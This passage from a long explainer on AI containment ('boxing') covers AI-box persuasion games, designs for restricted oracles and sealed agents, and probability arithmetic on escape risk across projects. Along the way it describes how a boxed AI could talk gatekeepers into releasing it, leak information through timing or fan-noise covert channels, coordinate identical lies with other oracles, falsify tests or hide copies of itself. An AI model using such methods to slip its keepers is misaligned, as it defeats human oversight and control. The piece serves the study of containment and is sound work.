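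The results offer some support for this. Among the 12 games with a known stake, gatekeepers released the AI in five of the seven where they stood to lose $40 or less, and in one of the five where they stood to lose more. But if money made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would turn up about one time in eight. The higher-stakes games also came later in each player's run, when gatekeepers had more information, and Alexei's run also included a rule change.

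Even the larger stakes were weaker incentives than they look. Alexei's $750 would have gone to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports Yudkowsky's work on AI safety, and a LessWrong member might not much mind giving money to it. A reader of datawitch's post suggested a better arrangement for games between friends, in which the gatekeeper's money goes to a charity that both players would prefer not to support.

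Datawitch accepted that the stakes in the game are lower but replied that the gatekeeper's task is also far easier. The gatekeeper has to last two hours, rather than do the job full-time with no end date, and the AI party is only human and can't break out through the software. These differences may not cancel out, and datawitch claimed only "weak evidence" that a superintelligence could get out. That seems about right to me for the games played without money. I would give a little more weight to those in which the gatekeeper had to pay after losing.

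The other standing objection is that a gatekeeper can just say no. One of Tuxedage's readers compared the experiment to persuading a hostile two-year-old to eat vegetables, where the child is far less intelligent than the adult but can still win through stubbornness. A reader of datawitch's post observed that prisoners can try to persuade their guards every day but almost never talk their way out. Tuxedage doesn't really dispute the objection, and tells gatekeepers that they should win by default.

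Still, the gatekeepers who lost knew they could refuse. Datawitch had gone in intending to refuse, and Tarwedge's stated goal was to keep the AI in by any means. Evidently, a person who can safely refuse won't necessarily keep refusing for hours.

The results may depend on who the gatekeepers were. The reader with the two-year-old wondered whether LessWrong's members let the AI out because they take arguments too seriously, more so than most people do. A more stubborn person might say that they saw no flaw in the argument but would sleep on it. Yudkowsky had designed the experiment for people who believed that a real AI could not beat them, but many of the later gatekeepers already believed that it could. Alexei put the chance at 99 per cent before he played, and datawitch was certain of it.

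Two of datawitch's readers doubted that any human could get out, and each offered to play the gatekeeper and bet at least $10,000 against $1,000. At those odds, a player who cares only about the money should take the AI's role if their chance of winning is above about 9 per cent. A lack of takers would be only weak evidence that nobody could win, however, because the players with the best records, Yudkowsky, Tuxedage and pinkgothic, all found the role draining and said they wanted to stop.

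### Secrecy, and a win in public

The wiki article *AI-box experiment* objects that keeping the conversations secret is contrary to the methods of science. A reader of datawitch's post pointed out that outsiders can't tell whether the gatekeepers in these stories merely agreed to pretend they had released the AI, either for a bribe or to spread the word about the danger. The reader proposed that a trusted third party read the log and answer a few questions about it, such as whether a bribe was paid.

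Tuxedage had already let two former opponents read game logs. Leotal read the log of the game with SoundLogic, and Alexei read the log of the game with the anonymous gatekeeper. Both confirmed the result and said that the players had kept to the rules. Neither was an outside auditor, but their statements make a simple hoax less likely. They don't show whether the arguments would work outside a game.

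Yudkowsky's defence of secrecy was that people who read a transcript would say it wouldn't have worked on them. One of Tuxedage's readers added that this would prove little, since the AI party might have used a different tactic on a different gatekeeper. Pinkgothic's log gave people a chance to see how readers actually respond. One did say that they would never have done what Tarwedge did, but found the log convincing all the same about what other people would do. A second thought that publishing made an escape far more plausible than secrecy could. A third still didn't believe the result, yet accepted that it seemed to be a real one and admitted to being confused. So Yudkowsky predicted the reaction correctly but seems to have overestimated the damage. (Pinkgothic had assumed that he would oppose publication, and learned from him by email that this was wrong.)

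A better argument for privacy is that publicity would change the game. Datawitch told Ra things that were not meant to be posted online, and thought the conversation would have gone differently without the expectation of privacy. A gatekeeper who knows the log will be public also has a strong reason not to give in.

But secrecy hinders anyone who wants to build a better box. Tuxedage's published hints helped the anonymous gatekeeper recognise what was happening and resist it. Pinkgothic published partly so that readers could develop "antibodies" to that kind of appeal. If familiarity with a tactic protects people even some of the time, withholding the logs deprives future gatekeepers of useful training material.

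### How far the results reach

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" and leaves readers to decide whether that is better than none. The answer depends on the claim. One genuine case is enough to show that a human can persuade someone who is determined to refuse, however many failures went unreported, and the games do support that claim. A sceptic who rejects it would have to suppose that all these gatekeepers were lying or never tried to win, including SoundLogic, who lost money and a perfect record.

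The games don't show that most people would give in. SoundLogic, Alexei and the anonymous gatekeeper thought that Tuxedage would beat the average person 80 to 90 per cent of the time, but nobody has tested this on a random sample of people. Tuxedage's own explanation for their praise was that people who have paid to play may talk up the experience to justify the price.

The games also do not show that boxing is useless, because the gatekeeper in the game has to decide alone. Pinkgothic thought that Tarwedge, who had just lost, would do very well guarding a real AI because he could take a break and ask others for advice. A superintelligence would have advantages that no human player has, and these might outweigh the advantages of real gatekeepers, but a game between two humans cannot measure that.

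One of datawitch's readers thought the result mattered for today's AI companies, where part of the safety screening is a person reading a model's text and deciding whether to approve the model for contact with the world. The reader suspected that many of these employees are too sure nobody could persuade them to approve a model wrongly, and proposed devising better safeguards instead of assuming this one is robust.

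## Designs for a box and arguments that none can hold, 2010 to 2025

In each game, one gatekeeper talked freely with the AI party for hours. From 2010, philosophers and computer scientists considered boxes that would let the AI communicate much less, and some argued that no box could be both safe and useful.

### Chalmers's leakproof world

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers suggested creating the first human-level AIs inside computer-simulated worlds. Such an AI could do as it liked in its own world without acting directly on ours. Its makers could watch it in many settings before deciding whether to give it more access. In the ideal version, which Chalmers called leakproof, nothing could get out of the simulation.

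He concluded that a truly leakproof world is "impossible, or at least pointless". An AI is useful or interesting to people only if it affects them, so they must at least be able to observe it, and observing it lets information out of the simulation. A simulation that nobody could observe would not leak, but there would be no reason to run it.

The leak matters because the observers can also let the AI out. An AI that knew about them could tell them which diseases it would cure and how many lives it would save in the coming months if they released it. Chalmers thought that a superintelligence could work out from human psychology which messages would get it released. It might not need to send any messages if it had read enough human writing to predict its observers, because it could behave inside its own world in whatever way would lead them to let it out.

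The keepers would therefore have to stop information from getting in as well. Chalmers advised them not to talk to the AI or tell it anything about people, and to remove any quirks in the simulated world that hint at a designer. Today's language models do not meet this condition, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

Chalmers was confident that a superintelligence in contact with people would get out if it wanted to, but his only evidence beyond his own reasoning was Yudkowsky's games. He still favoured virtual worlds for earlier and weaker systems, which people might be able to study for a while before losing control. He thought switching off the simulation could amount to genocide if the AIs inside were conscious, and suggested slowing its clock instead. Slowing the clock would also remove the main advantage of Vinge's prisoner, who had years to think between messages.

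### Narrowing the channel

Chalmers's argument leaves open how much information has to come out. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, whose 2012 paper defined the oracle, considered restricting what it may say and resetting it between questions. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took up Chalmers's problem in *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011). He proposed a protocol that he thought "might delay" the harm from superintelligence while letting people benefit from it.

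The most obvious restriction is to limit the length of the AI's answer. A bit is the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. A page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, carries up to 24,000 bits.

| Form of the answer | Bits | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 2 |
| One of 16 listed options | 4 | 16 |
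| A whole number from 1 to 1,000,000 | About 20 | 1,000,000 |
| A page of 3,000 characters | 24,000 | More than 10^7,000 |

If the keepers ask a yes-or-no question, they can decide in advance what they will do after either answer. The AI has no chance to add an argument, so Tuxedage's script would be useless to it. Nobody could prepare in the same way for a page of text, because the possible pages include every plea, threat and promise that fits on one.

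The limit has to cover everything the AI controls, including when it answers. If it can choose to answer at any second within an hour, the timing alone can carry nearly 12 more bits. Timing is one of Lampson's covert channels, and the keepers could close it by displaying every answer at a fixed time. Yampolskiy's *The AI containment problem* also gives the example of an AI that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan.

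Yampolskiy also wanted to restrict the questions to safe ones, which he defined as those people could answer without the AI's help. For example, a scientist might have two possible cures for cancer, each needing three years to develop and test, and ask the AI which to try first because he has no idea which is better. If exactly one of them works, choosing by coin toss would produce a cure after four and a half years on average. A truthful AI would cut that to three years. A hostile one could at worst raise it to six, because the scientist would still test the second cure after the first failed.

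This is a clever way to use an AI without trusting it, but few important questions meet its conditions. The scientist already had two candidates and a reliable test for each, whereas people would most want a superintelligence to suggest a cure that nobody had thought of. After years of good one-bit answers, keepers might also be tempted to ask for a sentence of explanation, and later for a page, so an AI could deliberately widen the channel just by being helpful.

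Short answers can also do great harm. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, questioned Lampson's advice to cap any leak that the customer can't close. If the confined program and the owner it leaks to can both reason and have enough general knowledge in common, they can agree, without discussing it, on which fact would hurt the customer most, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. The program then needs to send only the answer, which takes one bit.

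Capping the amount of information that leaks still works when the harm depends on many details, as Schroeder de Witt accepts, but it fails when a single fact causes most of the harm. An obvious example for an AI box is the question "Is this system safe to release?", which has a one-bit answer. Yampolskiy's rule would forbid the question, because people who could answer it reliably without the AI would not need to ask.

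The keepers can also reset the AI after each question, restoring it to the state it was in before they asked. It then can't learn what a particular keeper cares about or build on an earlier conversation. This would make it much harder for the AI to wear a gatekeeper down over several hours, as some AI parties did. But the keepers still remember its answers, so the effect on them can build up. They can also undo the reset by pasting old answers into a new question. A system that forgets each exchange is also of little use for research that takes months.

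Yampolskiy wanted to keep people away from the AI altogether. Only unintelligent programs would supervise it, maintain it and pass on its answers, and none of them would have the option of releasing it. This design protects against persuasion but gives up some protection against technical attacks, because the programs may have bugs. He also held that people should never let the AI out, which rules out the plan Yudkowsky was criticising in 2002. Yampolskiy (2022) later took the stronger position that nobody can fully control advanced AI.

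### Asking several oracles

Bostrom suggested another precaution in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The keepers could build several oracles with somewhat different code and information, put the same question to each, and look at the answer only if all of them agreed. A simple program would compare the answers, so no person would read an answer that only one oracle gave.

If three oracles each answer 10 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrongly, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong once in 1,000 questions. But if they learned from the same data and share misconceptions, they may all be wrong on the same 10 per cent. Comparing their answers would then reveal no errors, and the keepers would trust the wrong answers more than before.

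Deliberate deception is harder to handle. Oracles that all want to get out may give the same misleading answer without communicating, if each can guess what the others will say. Similarly, two friends who get separated in a city may both go to the main station because each expects the other to think of it. Schroeder de Witt cites several studies in which language models were good at this kind of coordination.

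Comparing the oracles' answers conflicts with limiting their length. A yes-or-no question has only one false answer, so any two oracles that lie will tell the same lie. Telling the same lie is much harder when the answer is a long number or a detailed design, but a longer answer gives an oracle more room to persuade. Two free-form essays would also never match word for word, so someone would have to read them to decide whether they agreed.

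### An agent with nothing to gain outside

All these designs assume that the AI may want to get out. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an AI intended not to want to, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions that earn it a numerical reward.

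BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Its work comes in episodes of m steps. At step j it acts to maximise only the reward it expects from the rest of the current episode:

V = E[r_j + r_(j+1) + … + r_(m−1)]

where r_j is the reward at step j and E stands for the expected value. The room has one door, and no information can leave while it is closed. If the operator opens it to leave, the episode ends.

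BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who has to leave the room first. By then the episode is over, and nothing that happens outside can add to the reward BoMAI was trying to get. Unlike Bostrom's pi calculator, BoMAI has no use for extra computers after the door opens. Cohen and colleagues therefore present it as an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis. They argue that it would keep to its task even if it knew exactly how to take over the world.

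The only persuasion that would benefit BoMAI is talking the operator, who decides its reward, into a higher score than its work deserves. The paper says the operator is there because some tasks, such as constructing a good argument, need a person to judge them, not as a safety measure. BoMAI's reward doesn't depend on what happens outside the room, so it has no incentive to plant a harmful idea for the operator to carry out, or to make sure that advice that looks good in the room also works outside.

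The mathematical results depend on large assumptions. BoMAI starts with a collection of possible models of the world, gives each a probability, and updates the probabilities as it learns. A human mentor sometimes chooses BoMAI's actions so that it can learn from them, and does so less often as BoMAI has less to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI will eventually earn at least as much reward as the mentor would, provided that its collection includes true models of the world and the mentor.

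The collection has to be enormous to meet that condition, for example every function that a computer could calculate. BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives, and Cohen and colleagues call BoMAI "not remotely tractable". They offer it as a precise algorithm to analyse, in the hope that a practical system could use the same safety features.

Cohen and colleagues' safety result is also about the long run, hence "asymptotically" in the title. BoMAI acts on its current best model, which early on could wrongly imply that events outside affect the current reward. BoMAI would then have a reason to influence those events. To address this, Cohen and colleagues specify which models BoMAI considers and how much initial weight each gets, and they make a further assumption. They conclude that BoMAI is "probably" unambitious in the limit. The whole argument also depends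 on the room really being sealed.

The design only works for tasks that fit inside an episode. The operator can judge a proof or a research proposal before leaving the room, but can't run a five-year drug trial there. Still, this is the only design of the group meant to make a successful escape worthless to the AI, and it doesn't depend on the operator being hard to persuade.

### Can anyone certify that an AI is safe to release?

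If a box held perfectly, experts could study the AI inside for as long as they liked before deciding whether to let it out. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argued that even then no procedure could guarantee the right decision. They based this on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing had shown in the 1930s that no single procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input.

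The proof shows that a perfect harm detector would solve the halting problem. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program that does two things:

1. Run T on I.
2. Harm humans.

Suppose a new program first runs another program, T, on an input, I, and then harms people. T runs in isolation and can't hurt anyone, so the new program harms people only if T halts. A detector that could judge whether any program is harmful could therefore be used to determine whether T halts on I. No procedure can do that for every T and I, so no such detector can exist.

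To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program. Predicting what it will do in every situation would then include predicting what all those programs do. The press covered the result widely when a journal published it in 2021, and some journalists took it to mean that AI safety was impossible.

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied the following month. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) traces the core of the argument to a theorem Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, and points out that the theorem concerns a procedure for judging all programs. Developers need to judge only one, and some programs are easy to predict, such as one that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras'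 theorem still has a proof.

CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence would run any program, because engineers could build one that doesn't. Humans can follow the steps of any program with pencil and paper, yet nobody thinks this makes them unpredictable in principle. Alfonseca and colleagues had doubted that restricting the AI would help, because techniques for proving software correct apply only to narrow classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains. A superintelligence working on epidemics or poverty would have the state of the world as its input. That is a serious practical difficulty, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

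In the journal version, Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) concede much of this. They say that no single algorithm can solve every case, and that at best people will have to accept an error rate that is arbitrarily small but above zero. This is too pessimistic in one respect, because a checker that approves only the programs it can prove harmless will never approve a harmful one, although it will reject some harmless ones. It is hard to build such a checker that ever approves anything as complicated as a useful AI. The checker would also need an exact definition of harm, which the proof does not provide because it treats harm as a single operation.

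The theorem also doesn't concern the strength of the box. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if a control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A box that never opens needs no prediction. Their proof relies on isolation working, since T can't hurt anyone while it runs. The title therefore claims more than the theorem, which shows only that no procedure can always determine correctly when to open the box.

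One of the paper's own examples shows that particular cases can be solved. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that does as much before halting as any machine with the same number of internal states can. No general procedure can identify all busy beavers, and in 2016 there were still about 40 five-state machines that people believed would run forever but could not prove would do so. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) settled the five-state case. They determined whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts and proved that the longest-running one that does halt takes 47,176,870 steps.

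This was the first new busy beaver value in over 40 years, so the example also supports Alfonseca and colleagues' view that such questions get hard very quickly. A superintelligence would be far more complicated than a machine with five states. But its developers could choose a design that is easier to analyse, while the mathematicians could not choose which machines they had to analyse.

### A box for testing

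In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy noted that careful developers would test a human-level AI before using it, and that the testing might itself be dangerous. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), they agreed with Vinge that containment is not a long-term solution. They wanted it only while developers are still trying to build an AI that shares human values or lets people correct it, because nobody is likely to get that right on the first attempt.

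An AI disconnected from the internet could still falsify its test results, interfere with the software that monitors it, or hide a copy of itself in the hardware and wait. The developers might then release it, believing it was safe. Keeping the AI away from its test results therefore matters as much as keeping it off the network.

Babcock and colleagues also checked the security record of the software that people would use to build a box. In every major sandboxing product they checked, a critical flaw had been discovered within the previous two years, and the rate of discovery suggested that many more remained. They recommended combining several dissimilar products so that a flaw in one would not compromise the whole box. Turchin (2021) borrowed the idea of several levels of defence from nuclear power plants.

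Some of their other advice deals with persuasion. Tripwires are alarms that detect dangerous behaviour and shut the AI down. A tripwire's report to the staff might have to leave out what the AI did, because the AI could have written them a message in the logs. Untrained people who work near the machine also need protection from anything it might show them.

The guidelines treat inconvenience as a security risk. If the box doesn't work with researchers' usual tools, or takes too long to set up, someone will eventually disable part of it to get their work done. Babcock and colleagues therefore proposed light, medium and heavy containment for different levels of danger. Heavy containment would prevent the AI from sending any message complex enough to manipulate a person.

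### Safety against usefulness

Heavy containment is safe partly because it stops the AI from doing most of what people would want it for. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an example at the start of *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, which is on the website for their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. An AI on computers buried in a dozen metres of concrete, where nobody can go near them, would be safe but would never cure cancer.

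Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that the AI may talk to one person, Alice, who uses its advice to build new technology. People would hardly need a superintelligence for technology they could invent themselves, so Alice will have to carry out many steps that she doesn't fully understand. They argue that the AI can then act in the world through Alice, whom they describe as its "arms and legs."

Even if nothing could persuade Alice to connect the AI to a network, she could still build a machine that connects it. Yudkowsky's rules didn't count this kind of escape as a win for the AI, so the games tested only part of the danger, and a gatekeeper who won every game could still fail to contain an AI.

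Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people lose the safety of a box as soon as they use what comes out of it. This seems right for an invention that nobody can check. But they treat all output as impossible to check, and some problems have solutions that are very hard to find but fairly easy to check.

The length of an AI's output matters much less when a machine checks it than when a person reads it, and mathematics has the clearest cases. Blanchard and colleagues wrote their busy beaver proof for Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof mechanically. A boxed AI could send out proofs in the same form. They might be millions of characters long, with ample room for manipulation, but no person would have to read them. The keepers would choose the statement to be proved, and the checker would tell them only whether the proof was valid.

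Some risk would remain. The checker could have a flaw that the AI exploits, or curious mathematicians could insist on reading the proof. The keepers would also have to choose their requests carefully, since even a correct proof would be dangerous if it showed how to break a widely used code.

Most of what people want from AI is harder to check than a proof. Tests can show that a medicine shrinks tumours but might miss an effect that appears ten years later, especially if the AI that designed it knew which tests people would run. Many cases fall in between, such as a short program that experts can read line by line. How useful a box can be depends on how much valuable work is easy to check, which none of these authors estimates.

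Armstrong argued in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* that oracles are "strictly safer" than AIs that can act freely. He was not optimistic about them, though, and warned that people could fall for an oracle's tricks or come to depend on it. An imperfect box may be worth having if the alternative is no box, but it is worth much less if having it leads people to build an AI they would not otherwise have built.

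Yudkowsky and Soares now regard this debate as "quaint", because companies are doing all they can to connect their AIs to the internet. Companies earn more from an AI that can read a customer's email and use the web than from one that only answers yes or no. Yudkowsky and Soares also think a company that kept its AI tightly boxed would lose control of the future to a more reckless competitor.

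## Why more projects make an escape more likely: the argument and its arithmetic

A box protects the world only from the AI inside it, and other projects may have AIs of their own. In *AI risk model*, Kaj Sotala (2016) considered what would happen if several organisations could build powerful AIs at around the same time. Sotala thought fierce competition made this more likely than one company gaining a long lead. Sotala argued that the more projects there are, the more likely it is that containment will fail in at least one, even if none of them is careless.

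A project here means an organisation that builds and holds its own powerful AI under its own isolation rules. The argument about numbers applies even to ten careful projects that would never free their AI on purpose, as long as each has some small chance of a mistake. Other projects might free theirs deliberately, and Sotala noted in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) that one group's successful box is of limited use if another group does that.

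### The formula

Sotala stated the claim in one sentence and gave no formula, but elementary probability supplies one. Let p be the chance that a given project's AI escapes within a year, and let n be the number of projects. Each project gets through the year without an escape with probability 1 − p. If the projects are independent, so that a failure at one has no bearing on the others, all n of them get through with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance P that at least one AI escapes is the remainder:

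P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose that p is 2 per cent. Nobody has measured this number, so it and everything worked out from it are illustrative.

| Projects | Years | Chance of at least one escape (illustrative, p = 2% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 1 | 9.6% |
| 10 | 1 | 18.3% |
| 10 | 5 | 63.6% |

The last row uses n = 50 because ten projects running for five years have 50 chances to fail. A single project running for 50 years at the same annual risk would give the same result.

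To keep the total risk of an escape from ten projects to 5 per cent a year, each would have to keep its own risk near 0.5 per cent. A lone project could run ten times that risk and meet the same target. If each of the ten ran a 2 per cent risk, the total would be 18 per cent. The managers of each project might reasonably think their own box was good enough, without anyone having agreed to that total.

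### The same sum for dangerous viruses

Klotz and Sylvester applied this formula to real laboratory accidents in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (2014). They estimated how often a worker catches a dangerous pathogen and carries it out of the building before anyone knows. They found four undetected or unreported infections in 2,044 laboratory-years of US records, or about 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one escape.

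Klotz and Sylvester also tried a more pessimistic figure. A government assessment of a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas implied a risk of 2.4 per cent a year, which gives ten such laboratories a 91 per cent chance of an escape in ten years. The government later cut its estimate to 0.11 per cent over the laboratory's 50-year life, which would give ten laboratories about a 0.2 per cent chance of an escape in ten years. A National Research Council committee objected that the new estimate rested on over-optimistic assumptions about human error.

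So two official estimates for the same building lead to results of 91 per cent and 0.2 per cent. The formula shows how risk accumulates, but it doesn't help people find p. For boxed AI, p is even harder to estimate because we have no record comparable to 2,044 laboratory-years, though the containment failures of 2026 are a start. The systems also become more capable every year, so a good record with last year's AI may be little evidence about this year's.

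Even so, biosafety researchers take accumulated risk seriously. In *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026) write that one facility probably poses a low risk in any one year, but that the risk is much higher across many facilities and years. They add that regulators, funders and laboratory managers don't always pay enough attention to the overall risk to society.

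### Faults that projects share

Real projects would not be fully independent, but this affects the size of P much more than the conclusion that more projects make an escape more likely. However the projects are connected, P can't be lower than the risk of the riskiest project or higher than the sum of all the risks. For ten projects with a 2 per cent risk each, P must lie between 2 and 20 per cent. Adding an eleventh can't reduce P unless it makes the other ten safer.

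The main reason P might be near the bottom of that range is common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards or several projects at once. For nuclear plants, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines such events as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes." A 2025 handbook from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a simple model, which assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures, called beta, affects the whole group at once and the rest affect only that component.

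The same model works for AI projects. Let c be the yearly chance of a fault that lets every AI out, and let q be the chance that a project fails for reasons of its own when no such fault occurs. Then

P = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − q)^n

If half of each project's 2 per cent comes from the common cause, c is 1 per cent and q is just over 1 per cent.

| Share of each project's 2% risk that is common to all | At least one of ten AIs escapes (illustrative) | All ten escape (illustrative) |
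|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | Practically never |
| A tenth | 16.8% | 0.2% |
| Half | 10.6% | 1% |
| All | 2% | 2% |

On average, 0.2 AIs escape per year in every row, so sharing faults only concentrates the escapes in fewer and worse years. This doesn't mean that projects should share their faults, because the best row depends on how much harm each additional escape does. The bottom row is the best if one escaped superintelligence would be as bad as ten, but it may well be the worst if people could recapture one escaped AI and not ten.

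Which row is most accurate depends on what the projects have in common. They might run their boxes on the same commercial sandboxing software, and Babcock and colleagues found critical flaws in every major product they checked. They might also hire the same outside evaluators, who would miss the same warning signs at each one. The projects would differ more in their staff, gatekeepers, rules and habits.

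Boxes may share faults even if projects build them separately. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested whether separate teams writing the same program make different mistakes. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models, and again found that many failures coincided. Projects that let AI write the software for their boxes could therefore have the same flaws.

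The AIs inside the boxes may be alike too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. Overlapping training data is one likely cause. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap in errors among more accurate models, so the overlap may grow as models improve. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single unusual input can make several similar models fail at once.

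If one AI discovers a flaw in a widely used sandbox, similar AIs elsewhere have a good chance of discovering it too. But a bad forecast is very different from an escape, and a correlation of 0.8 doesn't mean that four-fifths of the escape risk is common to all projects.

Experience with nuclear plants suggests that faults are shared less often. The NRC looked at 341 common-cause events between 1989 and 2021, and only about 10 per cent involved similar components in different reactor units. If AI projects were like reactor units, P would be close to the 18.3 per cent for independent projects. They may not be, because an AI could search for a weakness that all the projects share, and nothing inside a reactor does that.

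Uncertainty about p has a similar effect to a shared fault. Suppose 2 per cent is the average of two equally likely possibilities: boxes of this type never fail, or each has a 4 per cent chance of failing each year. Ten projects over five years then have a 43.5 per cent chance of at least one escape, down from 63.6 per cent, because there is an even chance that no number of projects would produce one.

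### What counts as one attempt?

If the AI talks its way out, it is less obvious whether n should be the number of projects, gatekeepers or conversations. A project may employ several gatekeepers, each of whom has many conversations with the AI, so a risk that looks tiny per conversation may be large per project.

Biosafety researchers have had trouble with the same choice. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make viruses more dangerous, quotes a comparison of published estimates. One set of infection records gave a yearly risk of 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per laboratory of starting a pandemic. Another gave 0.05 to 0.6 per cent per worker, or at least 50 times as much for a laboratory with ten workers. A virologist who started with the same data, but allowed for special precautions in his own experiments, calculated one pandemic every 33 billion years.

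Suppose that a boxed AI has three gatekeepers, who each talk to it five times a day on 250 days a year. Together they have 3,750 conversations with it in a year. If a gatekeeper gives in once in every 10,000 conversations, and the outcomes are independent, the AI has a 31 per cent chance of getting out within the year.

Suppose instead that one person in 100 can be persuaded and the other 99 will never give in. The chance that at least one of the three gatekeepers can be persuaded is then about 3 per cent. Once the AI has tried all three thoroughly, more conversations with them don't make an escape more likely.

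The AI-box games don't fully match either picture. Several gatekeepers refused for hours before they gave in, so persistence evidently matters. SoundLogic came to regret his decision, while datawitch expected to give in faster the second time. A conversation changes the gatekeeper, which makes the next attempt easier or harder for the AI.

For comparing a world of few projects with a world of many, the gatekeeper is probably the most useful unit. A new project might copy its software from a rival, but it will hire different people, and each of them is another chance for an AI to find someone persuadable. Shared software faults can keep P down, in the sense of the table above, but they do nothing to make the staff of ten companies alike. (Similar AIs might still hit on the same effective argument.)

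The risk also depends on how many gatekeepers must agree to open the box. If any one of them can open it alone, each additional gatekeeper adds to the risk. If three must all agree, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being persuadable, the chance that all three are persuadable is one in a million.

### The weakest project

Ten projects would hardly all have the same risk. When their risks differ, the formula becomes

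P = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

with a separate p for each project. Suppose nine projects have a risk of 0.5 per cent a year and the tenth has 10 per cent. The chance of at least one escape is 14 per cent, and most of it comes from the tenth.

| Change | Chance of at least one escape in a year (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0% |
| The nine strong projects become perfect | 10.0% |
| The weak project halves its risk | 9.2% |
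| The weak project closes | 4.4% |
| Ten new projects start, each at 0.1% | 14.8% |
| One new project starts, at 10% | 22.6% |

In this example, halving the riskiest project's risk lowers the total more than eliminating the risk from the other nine. Adding ten very safe projects barely changes the total, while adding one unsafe project raises it by more than eight percentage points. Sotala's claim still holds because every new project adds some risk, but the number of projects alone is a poor guide to the danger.

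This would be easier to act on if outsiders could tell which project was the weakest. A project's real p depends on things like whether the night staff follow the rules, which even the people running the project may not know.

### Layers multiply in the keepers' favour

Beren Millidge (2022), an AI researcher, pointed out that the same multiplication can help the people running the boxes as well as hurt them. A project can run its AI in a simulation, cut it off from networks, scan its thoughts with automatic tools, limit what it learns and wire explosives to the data centre, at the same time. To escape, the AI has to get past every one of these layers.

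If an AI gets past each of three independent layers 30 per cent of the time, it gets past all three 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Ten such projects have a 24 per cent chance of at least one escape.

Extra layers reduce the risk faster than extra projects increase it. With five layers of the same quality, one project's risk is 0.24 per cent and ten projects together have a risk of 2.4 per cent, which is less than the risk of a single project with three layers. If the layers really are independent, adding about two layers to each project can offset a tenfold increase in the number of projects.

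Millidge doesn't think the layers are independent, and calls the simple model "overly rosy". An AI clever enough to defeat one layer is more likely to defeat the others, and against a superintelligence the correlations are probably all close to 1. If so, an AI that could pass any layer could pass them all, and three layers would protect no better than one. Each project would then have a 30 per cent risk of an escape, and ten projects would have a 97 per cent chance of at least one.

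Dependence therefore makes an escape somewhere less likely when different projects share a fault, but makes an AI more likely to get out when the layers around it share one. The riskiest arrangement would be ten projects that differ from each other, each with layers that all fail for the same reason.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for shared weaknesses among seven techniques for giving an AI acceptable goals by listing which of seven general problems could defeat each one. The three techniques that fit most easily into current training methods shared almost all their weaknesses. Two others, having AIs debate each other and adjusting a model's internal representations, had largely different weaknesses. Dung and Mai describe the analysis as exploratory, and it concerns an AI's goals more than its confinement, but it gives some support to the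 idea that people can deliberately choose layers of protection that fail in different ways.

Millidge still sees reasons for hope. A boxed AI doesn't know exactly what defences it faces, and it probably gets only one try, because its keepers will shut it down if they catch it. The keepers also learn from each failed attempt. The last two advantages weaken with more projects, because ten AIs get ten tries between them, and what one project learns from a failed escape helps the other nine only if it shares the lesson.

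Millidge worries more about a project that keeps adjusting its AI until it passes the safety tests. The same formula applies, with n now counting versions of one AI at one project. Suppose every version is dangerous, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing anyway. After 20 versions, the chance that at least one has passed is 64 per cent. The project then releases the AI in good faith, which is not strictly an escape.

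### Rationing the questions

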